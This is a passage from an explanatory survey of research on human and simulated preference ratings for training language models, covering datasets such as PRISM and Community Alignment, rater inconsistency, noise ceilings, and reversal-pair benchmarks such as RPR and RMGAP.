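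PRISM is less useful for studying how one person's preferences change with the situation. Participants rarely had reason to ask the same thing for two purposes, and each prompt has only one rater. The models also had instructions to keep answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't decide the ratings. That is enough for the paint joke but hardly enough for a derivation that also deals with violet.

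### Community Alignment

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compare a typical preference study to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. To find out how limited the usual choices are, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among answers to 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips.

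For most prompts, the researchers had picked three of the answers to differ on one of two dimensions from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's work on world values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival", meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. In every country, people varied widely on both. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

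Drawing several answers from a model hardly widened the range of values they expressed. Averaged across models, a set of four independently drawn answers included a traditional one for 15% of prompts and a survival-oriented one for 30%. Making a model's word choices more random didn't reliably widen the range either. For the sky prompt, this would be like getting four similar paragraphs about scattering, so a party planner's choice among them wouldn't reveal a taste for jokes.

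To fix this, Zhang, Milli and colleagues have one model write all the candidates together, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets containing a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%.

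They then tested whether the wider choice of answers helps a model learn. They took prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge pick whichever answer better fitted a given value. They trained small and medium-sized Llama models on these picks and compared each with its untrained original. When the target was traditional values, the small model trained with one common method won 49% of comparisons if the candidates came from a single model in the usual way, 56% if they were PRISM's own answers from 21 models, and 81% if they were deliberately varied. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a set of candidates, not whether people would like the outcome. The varied answers also didn't always help. When the researchers only put example choices in the small model's prompt, it won 43% of comparisons on survival values.

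The Community Alignment dataset, collected in 2025, uses this method. Its 3,603 raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons per rater (median) | 19 | 67 |
| Answers shown | Up to four, then two per turn | Four |
| What raters do | Rate each answer on a slider | Pick the best |
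| Prompts | The rater's own | Set prompts, then the rater's own |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | None | 2,582 |
| Reasons | A comment on each conversation | An explanation for 44% of comparisons |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |

In the first turn, three of the four candidate answers were deliberately varied and the fourth was an ordinary Llama answer. In later turns, raters wrote the prompts and all four answers were varied. The researchers told raters to judge by their own opinion and not by what the company might value. To catch careless raters, they included training tasks with only one relevant answer. For instance, a request for a science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. They removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

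The overlap on set prompts makes this dataset much better than PRISM for separating differences between people from differences between questions. But raters had to read instructions and explain their choices in English, so people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese are missing. A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the candidates. It varied them by values, which may not produce a funny answer or a rigorous one, so a study of humor or rigor should tell the model to vary that quality. Varied candidates show which tastes exist, but they exaggerate how often people would disagree about an ordinary chatbot's answers, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often those tastes matter in daily use.

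### Predicting a known person's judgments

Collecting judgments from people is slow and expensive, so researchers also use models in their place. One approach gives the model a real person's past judgments and asks it to predict the next one. He et al. tested this with 32 trained raters. Twenty-one judged pairs of replies for helpfulness and 21 for harmlessness, with ten doing both. Each rater made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. For each rater and task, they drew the model's examples from 40 judgments and tested its predictions on the other 60.

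PersonaJudge makes each prediction in two steps. The model first receives comparisons labelled only by whether the rater had a preference, and predicts whether the rater would have one in the new comparison. If it predicts a preference, it then receives examples in which the rater chose a reply, and predicts which reply the rater would pick. This lets the model predict "neutral", but the second step can't correct a mistake in the first.

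Without personal examples, the four models tested were right an average of 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, where random guessing gives 33%. With examples, the averages rose to 48% and 51%. The best overall setting used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, with eight examples and the rater's reasons. It reached 58% and 56%, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same model without examples. These gains are probably slightly too high, since He and colleagues picked that setting from 64 by its results on the same test items.

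Some of PersonaJudge's improvement comes from using the individual rater's own examples. Replacing them with another rater's lowered performance by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. When a rater disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge correctly predicted the rater's answer about 36% of the time, whereas predicting the majority's answer would always be wrong. But a much simpler rule, which always predicts the rater's own most frequent answer (such as "neutral"), did about as well overall, and PersonaJudge did not significantly beat it.

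Raters' explanations helped more than anything else in the examples. Raters gave them aloud while watching a replay of their session. Adding the explanations raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness, while adding automatic records of clicks and reading time lowered it. Explanations took about five times as long per item to collect as those records. However, accuracy levelled off after about four examples, so a researcher may need explanations for only a few of each person's judgments.

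People who often chose "neutral" were hard to predict, as were people who often disagreed with the majority. The correlation between neutral answers and accuracy was −0.89 for helpfulness but only −0.27 for harmlessness. This is a problem for a test of varying preferences, because the simulation is least reliable for the people whose tastes differ most from the norm. He and colleagues also didn't ask raters to repeat their judgments, so it is unclear how much better any predictor could have done.

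### Playing a person from a description

Another approach gives a model a written profile of a person and asks it to choose as that person would. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) used gpt-6-luna to play invented students who choose between answers from six tutors. One tutor insists on proofs, for example, and another prefers analogies.

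For every comparison, the researchers varied which answer came first and which was labeled A. This gave four versions of the prompt, and they sampled four choices from each. The judge favored the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 on the scale of Bradley-Terry score differences, enough to turn an even choice into a 56% to 62% chance of picking that answer. Averaging over both orders removes a constant bias. But the judge's preferences in the two orders correlated at only 0.65 to 0.72, so for many pairs the order changed the judgment in a way that averaging doesn't correct.

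The strongest preferences were also compressed. If the judge picks an answer n times out of four, the researchers estimate the score difference as

log((n + ½) / (4 − n + ½)).

The halves keep the estimate finite when the choice is unanimous. With n = 4, the highest possible estimate is log 9, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. About 40% of the pairs reached this ceiling, with all 16 choices on one side. A student who would take the derivation 99 times in 100 therefore usually appears as someone who would take it 90 times. The ceiling is this low because there are so few samples, and 20 choices per prompt would raise it to about 98%.

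The judge was more reliable about a student's general taste than about how that taste changes from one question to the next. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 to 0.96 for general taste and 0.82 to 0.87 for changes between questions, which is the relevant range for tests of changing preferences.

Two of the researchers judged 204 of the comparisons without seeing the model's choices. The model agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the two agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This small difference could be due to chance. In the 142 cases where the two researchers agreed, the model chose the same answer 119 times. The model's probabilities were less reliable than its choices. When it gave its chosen answer a probability between 70% and 90%, averaging 80%, the researchers chose that answer only 66% of the time.

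This check shows that the model reads a profile about as well as a careful person does, but not that a real student who fits the profile would choose the same answer, because the two human judges were also guessing. A second model agreed with gpt-6-luna on 81% of the comparisons, more often than the judges agreed with each other, so agreement between models is weak evidence that either is right about people.

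### Whether a model's judgments fit together

A simulated rater may also contradict itself. In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single utility could account for a model's judgments. A utility here is a fixed dollar value for each item, and an offer is worth the item's value minus its price:

U(offer) = U(item) − price.

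Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, received a description of what someone wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Some questions asked for the most that person would pay for one item. Others showed two offers and asked how much the second one's price would have to change to make them equally attractive.

A model's estimates of what a person would pay for each option should match its direct comparisons of the options. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $200 for room A and $260 for room B. If A costs $150 and B costs $190, A leaves the person $50 better off and B $70. When asked to compare the offers directly, the model should answer that B could cost $20 more before the two were equal. If it answers that B would have to cost $10 less for the offers to be equal, no set of room values fits both answers, and the preferred room depends on how the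 researcher asked.

Each model answered 300 such questions 15 times, which averages out most random variation. For every model, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that its judgments fit one utility per person and set of items. Even the best-fitting values differed from the models' answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, with Claude Opus 4.8 having the highest rate.

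These percentages don't carry over to the joke and the derivation, because answers to prompts have no prices. Ford and colleagues also collected no human judgments, and people are inconsistent about money too. Still, the result is a good reason not to mix formats. If a simulated party planner scores some answers one at a time and compares others in pairs, the two sets of judgments may reflect different preferences.

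### When a simulated rater is acceptable

A simulated rater is acceptable when the conclusion doesn't depend on what real people want. Puech and colleagues use theirs to compare learning methods on the same table of simulated choices. They present it as a testbed for algorithms, not as evidence about students. Simulation is also reasonable for trying out instructions or removing poor answer pairs before people see them. Simulation alone can't support claims about how many people want humour, how often their preferences reverse, or whether they are better off with a personalised assistant.

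Researchers who use simulated users to make claims about people should check the simulation against new judgments from the people it is meant to represent. The simulation should predict those judgments better than the same model does without personal information, and better than a baseline that always predicts each person's most frequent answer. The sample should include people with minority tastes and people who often have no preference, because an average can hide failures on both groups. Researchers should show every pair in both orders and set aside the pairs where the order changes the winner.

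The check should also cover cases where a preference reverses with context. A simulated user can correctly predict that someone generally likes jokes, yet still pick the joke on the night before the exam, when that person wouldn't. Measuring this well takes a fair number of judgments. With 204 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference between the model's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other was 12.5 points wide, and halving that width would take roughly 800 comparisons.

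## Telling a real change of preference from an unstable answer

People's choices are the standard for checking a simulated rater, but people don't always make the same choice twice. Suppose someone picks the paint joke for a children's party on Monday and the derivation for the same party on Thursday. They may have changed their mind, been indifferent, or misread one of the answers. A researcher who asked about the party on Monday and the exam on Thursday could mistake any of these for an effect of the context.

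### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In psychology and economics, "preference reversal" usually means that two ways of asking about the same options produce conflicting answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose one bet from each of several pairs. The bets were imaginary, and each pair had a safe bet and a risky bet with about the same average payout. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who values the safe bet more should choose it and ask more for it. But 127 of the students asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the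 safe one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it down far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

They also tested whether careless answers could explain the result. In their error model, each student has the same true favourite in both tasks but sometimes reports the opposite. If p is the chance that the true favourite is the safe bet, fitting the data would require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. At the closest possible value, p = 0.5, the model predicts equally many conflicts in each direction. However, students chose the safe bet and priced the risky one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

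Repeating a question doesn't always expose a conflict between a person's choices and prices. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic record a student who chose the safer of two bets all three times he was asked. His prices implied the opposite preference each time, since he priced the safer bet at 400 points throughout and the other at 500, 650 and 550.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, instead of looking them up. He thinks the evidence best fits the view that a preference doesn't exist until someone is asked for it, at least for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The preference they construct depends on the question. For example, people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. The rate of these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes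 were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, probably because setting a price no longer drew attention to the size of the prize.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, separated the effect of how a question is asked from ordinary variability in people's answers. The classic preference reversals largely disappeared when they inferred the value of each bet from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money, but were common when the same people stated values directly.

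A reversal caused by context differs from one caused by how the question is asked, because the situation changes while the question stays the same. An exam gives someone a reason to want the derivation, but replacing a choice with a slider gives them no such reason. A test must therefore use the same question in both contexts.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They argue that researchers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They draw partly on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to answer without having an opinion. Such answers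 are called non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response.

| Kind | What lies behind the rating | Example: one person's scores for one reply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment that depends on what the rater happens to notice | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
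| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 | Use it for training and allow for differences between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose to tell these apart by checking consistency. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or compare a rater's positions on different items about the same value. On a 100-point scale, a rater's consistency is the share of repeated items on which the two scores differ by at most a set amount, such as 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues treat inconsistency on a repeated item as a sign of a non-attitude, inconsistency on a reworded item as a sign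 of a constructed preference, and an effect of order as a sign of haste or of anchoring on what came first. They ran the repetition and rewording checks but not the order check.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

In PRISM, participants scored models' replies on a slider, and some prompts were repeated by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues found these repeats with a program that scores how similar two prompts are, using a threshold of 0.9, where 1 means identical. They called a pair of ratings by one person inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent, and the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs.

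These figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other cases, the participant scored two different replies, and giving a joke and a derivation different scores is not a contradiction. A robustness check in the paper gives a rate of 55% at the same threshold across 43,933 pairs. Many of those pairs may also be different replies to the same prompt, since PRISM showed up to four replies to each opening message.

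The researchers then examined the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were the same but the scores differed, by 35 points on average. They classified 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

In the most extreme example, a participant wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the participant scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A preference about greetings seems unlikely to explain such different scores, but the participant may have scored the reply relative to the others on the screen, which could have differed each time.

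The sample has only 44 cases, and several can come from one person, since three scores for one greeting make three pairs. It includes only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so it can't show how often people score the same reply consistently. The coders classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but this result follows partly from the method. They had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they had decided that nobody could have one about a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

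### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar requests. With a lower similarity threshold of 0.7, they found seven pairs of requests. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of the 673 resulting pairs of ratings (36%).

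Some of those differences were reasonable, because the researchers judged only three of the seven pairs of requests to be equivalent. In one of the other four, one request asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. On the three equivalent pairs, 71% of the ratings differed by no more than 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30, and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. On the four unequal pairs, 7.9% of people rated the milder request more than 15 points worse.

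Only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the decisions are open to dispute. For example, people rated one of the reactor requests 15 points higher on average. The wording may have swayed them, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or they may have seen a real difference between the requests.

### Harm labels that flip

To find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a measure that doesn't require repeats. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

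inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random.

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across all requests. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. For 18.6% of requests, removing the high-ratio raters flips the majority's verdict on whether the request is harmful.

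So the labels depend on whose ratings count, but this doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. A rater who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones gets a high ratio, because their ratings vary widely within the theme. Giving every privacy question 95 produces a low ratio and a high average, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. For the detailed results, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 verdicts flipped when the researchers drew only from the low-ratio half, and 11 when they drew only from the high-ratio half. They don't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

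### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that existing statistical methods, such as estimating a separate error rate for each rater, are not enough to deal with unstable answers. Their first reason is that the four kinds of response need different remedies, which is convincing because estimating an error rate can't fix a badly worded question. They also argue that inconsistent raters tend to give milder harm scores, which symmetrical noise wouldn't produce. This argument is weaker because it relies on the spread measure.

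Inattention would explain the inconsistent ratings more simply than missing or constructed preferences would. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies vary with content and wording and persist among raters who pass attention checks. This doesn't rule out inattention, because a rater can pass a check and later score a greeting carelessly.

Errors that lean one way don't average out over many ratings. This is the reply to the view that current training works well enough because errors cancel out. But Ghafouri and colleagues agree that nobody yet knows how common these one-sided errors are or how much they affect trained models. They also accept that human ratings may matter less as developers rely more on answers that a program can check, though safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on people's judgments.

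Repeats also cost money. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to detect extreme cases but not to rank raters precisely. If a rater's true agreement rate is 68%, the margin of error after 20 repeats is about 20 percentage points.

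### Raters who steadily read a criterion differently

Consistency checks can't detect that raters interpret a question differently if each rater sticks to one interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. This problem is called measurement non-invariance.

Suppose two raters are asked which of the two sky answers is more "engaging". One takes this to mean funny and always picks the joke, while the other takes it to mean intellectually absorbing and always picks the derivation. Neither rater's choice depends on which answer comes first. They may disagree only because they interpret "engaging" differently, even though their choices look like a difference in taste.

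Researchers can interview raters about how they understood the criterion, or test statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. Making the criterion more specific takes less work. If both raters pick the joke when the criterion is "makes a child laugh", their earlier disagreement may have been about what "engaging" means. To find out whether their tastes also differ, researchers can ask each rater which answer they would rather receive.

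### How often people repeat a choice

In the three-day repeat from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

To see what 68% implies, suppose that each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. "Wrong" here means that it differs from the person's true preference. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement A is

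A = (1 − e)² + e².

The smaller solution for the error rate is e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2. With A = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and e is 0.2, so one answer in five is wrong.

An "error" in this sense needn't be a mistake, because answers can vary even when someone has a real preference, if the options are close in value. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who slightly prefers the joke will sometimes pick the derivation. If they pick the joke 62% of the time, two separate choices will agree only 53% of the time. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which people could accept or refuse the same gamble on up to 14 occasions. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted at 16 cents, but his answers varied for the amounts in between.

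### The ceiling on prediction

If 20% of recorded answers are wrong, a predictor that always gives the true preference will match only 80% of them. This limit, called the noise ceiling, is higher than the 68% agreement between two human answers because either of those answers can be wrong, while a perfect prediction adds no errors of its own.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the retest agreement of 73.9%. If the test and retest answers have equal error rates, that agreement implies a maximum accuracy of about 85%, 12 points above the model's.

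The ceiling may be lower if some choices are harder than others. Suppose people are certain about 36% of comparisons and toss a coin for the other 64%. Their agreement is still 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, but now no predictor can do better than 68%. An agreement of 68% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 68% to 80%, depending on how the errors are distributed. For the strong preferences, the range is 74% to 85%, so the model may be close to the ceiling or well below it.

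With only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 57% to 78%. That implies an error rate between 13% and 31% and, if errors are equally likely in every comparison, a ceiling between 69% and 87%. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the comparisons came from only ten people.

### Correcting a count of reversals

If two answers to the same question agree 68% of the time, a researcher who asks about the party once and the exam once should expect 32% of choices to differ even if the context has no effect.

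Suppose 45% of choices flip. Subtracting 32 from 45 gives 13%, but this is too low because errors also hide some real reversals. Let q be the share of choices for which the person's true preference reverses. A real reversal shows up as a flip if both answers are right or both are wrong, which has probability A. If the true preference stays the same, a flip appears when exactly one answer is wrong, which has probability 1 − A. The observed flip rate F is therefore

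F = qA + (1 − q)(1 − A), so q = (F − (1 − A)) / (2A − 1).

With F = 0.45 and A = 0.68, q is 0.13 / 0.36, or about 36%. Out of 100 choices, about 36 involve a real reversal, of which 25 show up as flips and 11 do not. Among the other 64, errors produce about 20 false flips. So nearly half of the 45 observed flips are false, and the formula can't be used to identify them.

To identify individual reversals, a researcher can ask twice in each context and accept a reversal only if both answers for the party favour one reply and both answers for the exam favour the other. With e = 0.2, only 5% of the unchanged preferences would be wrongly accepted as reversals, compared with 32% when each question is asked once, but only 41% of the real reversals would be accepted.

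The direction of the flips provides another check. As in Lichtenstein and Slovic's error model at p = 0.5, random errors produce equal numbers of flips each way if they are equally common in both contexts. Such errors would lead some people to pick the derivation for the party and the joke for the exam. If all the real reversals go the expected way, the 45% should be about 33% expected flips and 12% backward ones. Equal numbers in both directions would suggest that the context has no consistent effect.

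The correction assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for every pair and in both contexts. People who remember their earlier choice will repeat it more often, which makes their answers look more reliable than they are. A real change of taste during the three days makes them look less reliable. The formula also allows only two answers, but participants in the memory study could choose "about the same". Switching to that option counted as a failure to repeat the choice, so some of the 32% were not reversals. An exam candidate may be surer of their choice than a party planner, so a study should measure retest agreement separately in each context, using its own participants and answers.

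Even if all these assumptions hold and the 45% is exact, the 95% interval for agreement means the share of real reversals could be from about 14% to 41%. With 500 independent repeats instead of 75 and the same agreement rate, that range would narrow to about 32% to 39%. The flip rate needs a large sample too, because the formula multiplies any error in it by 2.8. If the 45% came from only 100 choices, its margin of error of about 10 points would add a margin of about 27 points to the estimate of real reversals.

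## Building answer pairs whose ranking reverses

Estimating how often a context changes people's choices takes many repeated judgments. A model test can avoid much of that work by using only cases where the context clearly ought to change the choice. The usual test item is a reversal pair, which consists of one prompt, two good answers, and two contexts that each favor a different answer. For the sky prompt, the answers are the joke and the derivation, and the contexts are the party and the exam.

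### Why a context-blind model scores 50%

A context-blind model ranks the two answers the same way in both contexts, so it is right in only one of them. If it ranks the joke higher, it is right for the party and wrong for the exam. Its accuracy is 50% whichever answer it ranks higher. A stricter rule passes an item only if the model is right in both contexts. A context-blind model then scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

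Without reversed pairs, a model can score well on a test while ignoring the context. Preference Bench, an earlier set of comparisons, gives a criterion with each pair of answers but doesn't include a second criterion that reverses the ranking. When Pitis and colleagues removed the criteria, nine models still picked the labelled answer 80% to 95% of the time. On RPR, their own set of reversal pairs, the same models scored 49% to 52% without context. These scores aren't exactly 50%, probably because each model was tested on only one of the two contexts for each pair. For comparison, a thousand coin tosses would usually come up heads between 47% and 53% of the time.

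A model can use the context and still score 50%. Suppose that without context, a model scores the joke b points above the derivation, and that each context moves this lead by s points towards its own answer. The lead is then b + s for the party and b − s for the exam, so the model is right both times only if s is larger than the size of b. With b = 2 and s = 1.5, the leads are 3.5 and 0.5, so the model picks the joke both times. Switching from the party to the exam cuts the lead by 3 points, but the model still scores 50%, the same as one that ignores the context. With b = 0.5 and the same s, the leads are 2 and −1, and the model gets both right. The answers should therefore be about equally attractive without context. Otherwise the score depends on the model's initial preference for one answer as well as on how well it uses the context.

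### The RPR procedure

Pitis and colleagues started with the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and dropped those with an explicitly correct answer, which left 42,000. For each prompt, a program drew seven preference categories at random and removed the one that GPT-4 Turbo had chosen most often so far, which kept a few categories from dominating. GPT-4 Turbo received the other six and wrote two specific criteria, each from a different category.

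GPT-4 Turbo then wrote an answer to suit each criterion. To make the answers look like the work of different systems, it gave each one an extra quality from a category that neither criterion used. As a result, the answers also differ in ways unrelated to the criteria.

Next, GPT-4 Turbo acted as a critic. Its instructions said that the system proposing the items "usually generates invalid proposals" and told it to reject when in doubt. It had to discuss five requirements one by one before giving a verdict, and could accept an item only if it met all five. The prompt had to be realistic and complete, each criterion had to make its own answer clearly better (counted as two requirements), a fair number of people had to hold each criterion, and both answers had to be high-quality. About 32,000 pairs passed, or roughly three quarters of the prompts. Either the proposals were much better than the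 instructions suggested, or the critic was more lenient than the researchers intended.

The model then wrote a scenario of up to 100 words for each criterion, and criticised and revised its own draft. The scenario had to make the criterion reasonable without mentioning it. A second filter checked that each scenario was realistic and made the intended answer clearly better. If either half of a pair failed, the researchers dropped the whole pair. They finished with 10,167 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, about a quarter of the number of prompts they started with. No prompt appears in both sets.

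The second filter didn't check whether a scenario revealed the criterion. A scenario that reveals it is more likely to pass, because the right answer is more obvious.

The pineapple-pizza item, with its nutritional and economic criteria, shows the problem. In the first scenario a student is writing for a nutrition class, and in the second a student is entering a business studies competition. A reader could infer much of each criterion from these settings alone. But the first scenario also includes the requirement that the argument be "backed by credible nutritional information and historical context", which nearly repeats the criterion. In the second, the student wants to "highlight the economic benefits", and the matching answer contains the phrase "examine the economic benefits". A program that only counted shared keywords could choose the right answer in both scenarios.

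The prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay, but each answer, as Pitis and colleagues print it, is a single paragraph that ends with a statement of what the essay will cover. The ranking still reverses because both answers have the same fault, but the critic should have rejected the item for low quality.

### The human check, and one model in every role

The human raters agreed with the labels on 97 of 100 comparisons with criteria (95% interval 94% to 100%) and 95 of 100 with scenarios (91% to 99%). They judged blind, with the answers in random order. But the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what sort of distinction each item was supposed to draw, so outsiders might agree less.

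Each comparison also covered only one context. If 95% of the scenario labels are right and errors are independent, both labels are right in about 90% of pairs. The check covered only the labels, so it doesn't establish that ordinary people would hold the criteria.

Because GPT-4 Turbo writes, filters and labels the items, one mistake can pass through every stage. If it confuses a confident tone with rigour, it will write a confident answer, approve it and label it the rigorous one. Another model could then score well by making the same mistake. The researchers' own reward model, trained on the other RPR pairs, matched 98.5% of the criterion labels in the test set, slightly more than the human raters did. It may be good at the task, but it may also have learned some of GPT-4 Turbo's tendencies.

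The researchers kept items that are "easy" once the context is known, because harder ones are more often ambiguous. Failures are therefore informative, since an unclear item can't explain why a model picks the joke for the exam. Success is less informative because real users often give weak or conflicting hints, and because the test can't rank models once most of them score near the top.

*PairPref* divides the work among models from different companies. GPT-5.5 writes the items, DeepSeek V4 Flash verifies them, and a Qwen model checks whether the replies give the answer away without the context. Two human annotators also assessed 200 pairs. Both supported the original labels on 180 pairs, and both thought the labels should be reversed on 16. The researchers had reworded situations in 107 of the 200 pairs before this check, and all 20 pairs without full support were among them. A revision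 meant to improve an item can reverse the correct label, so labels need to be checked again after every edit.

Test builders can also start from choices people have already made. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. GPT-4o read each prompt with its two answers and proposed criteria favouring each answer, so one set of criteria matches the visitor's vote and the other reverses it. Two annotators found both answers acceptable in over 92% of 50 sampled comparisons.

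The prompts in this set are real, and in many of the pairs a person's choice supports one half. But the visitor never stated a criterion, so GPT-4o's guess at the reason may be wrong. No vote supports the reversed half, and visitors declared a tie in about a fifth of the comparisons.

Jia and colleagues also make some items harder without changing the labels. They remove some of the criteria, add irrelevant ones, or swap in a few that favour the other answer. Most of the original criteria stay, so the same answer should still rank higher. For example, the exam candidate might also mention that she enjoys a joke. But if some criteria matter more than others, one added criterion could outweigh several of the original ones and make the label wrong.

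### RMGAP's four answers and twelve requests

RPR keeps the context separate from the prompt, whereas Zhou and Li write it into the user's request. To build RMGAP, they collected 5,551 prompts from seven public datasets covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. They removed prompts that assign the model a role, such as those containing "you are" or "imagine", because a role could itself favour one style. They also removed duplicates and prompts with non-English text, leaving 3,371.

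Each prompt received four answers with widely separated style profiles. Seven models wrote the answers, so that no single model's habits would dominate. Two others, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for quality, variety of style and agreement in meaning. The answers needed at least 7 on each measure, and GPT-5.1 settled disagreements. Programs checked the mathematics and code, and removed safety items in which a model had refused to answer.

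A model then read all four answers and wrote a new request for each one, describing a situation in which that answer was the only logical fit. The same reviewers scored the requests, and a model wrote two paraphrases of each. This produced 1,097 items, each with four answers and twelve requests, for a total of 13,164 requests.

A context-blind model, which ranks the four answers the same way for every request, picks the best of the four 25% of the time and gets 50% of the pairwise comparisons right. The paraphrases test whether a ranking stays the same when only the wording changes. A context-blind model always passes this test, so consistency is little evidence that a model follows the context unless its accuracy is also high.

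The filters let some weak items through. The requests need an average score of 7, so three requests that score 9 can compensate for one that scores 1. A paraphrase passes if a program rates its similarity to the original at 0.70 or more. In PluriHarms, the same threshold matched several requests that differed in meaning. RMGAP's error rate is probably lower, because a model wrote its variants as paraphrases, but a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that a variant keeps the original meaning.

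Zhou and Li also inspected a random 20% of the items (about 220) by hand. They don't report an agreement rate or how many items were faulty, so there is less evidence for the accuracy of RMGAP's labels than for RPR's.

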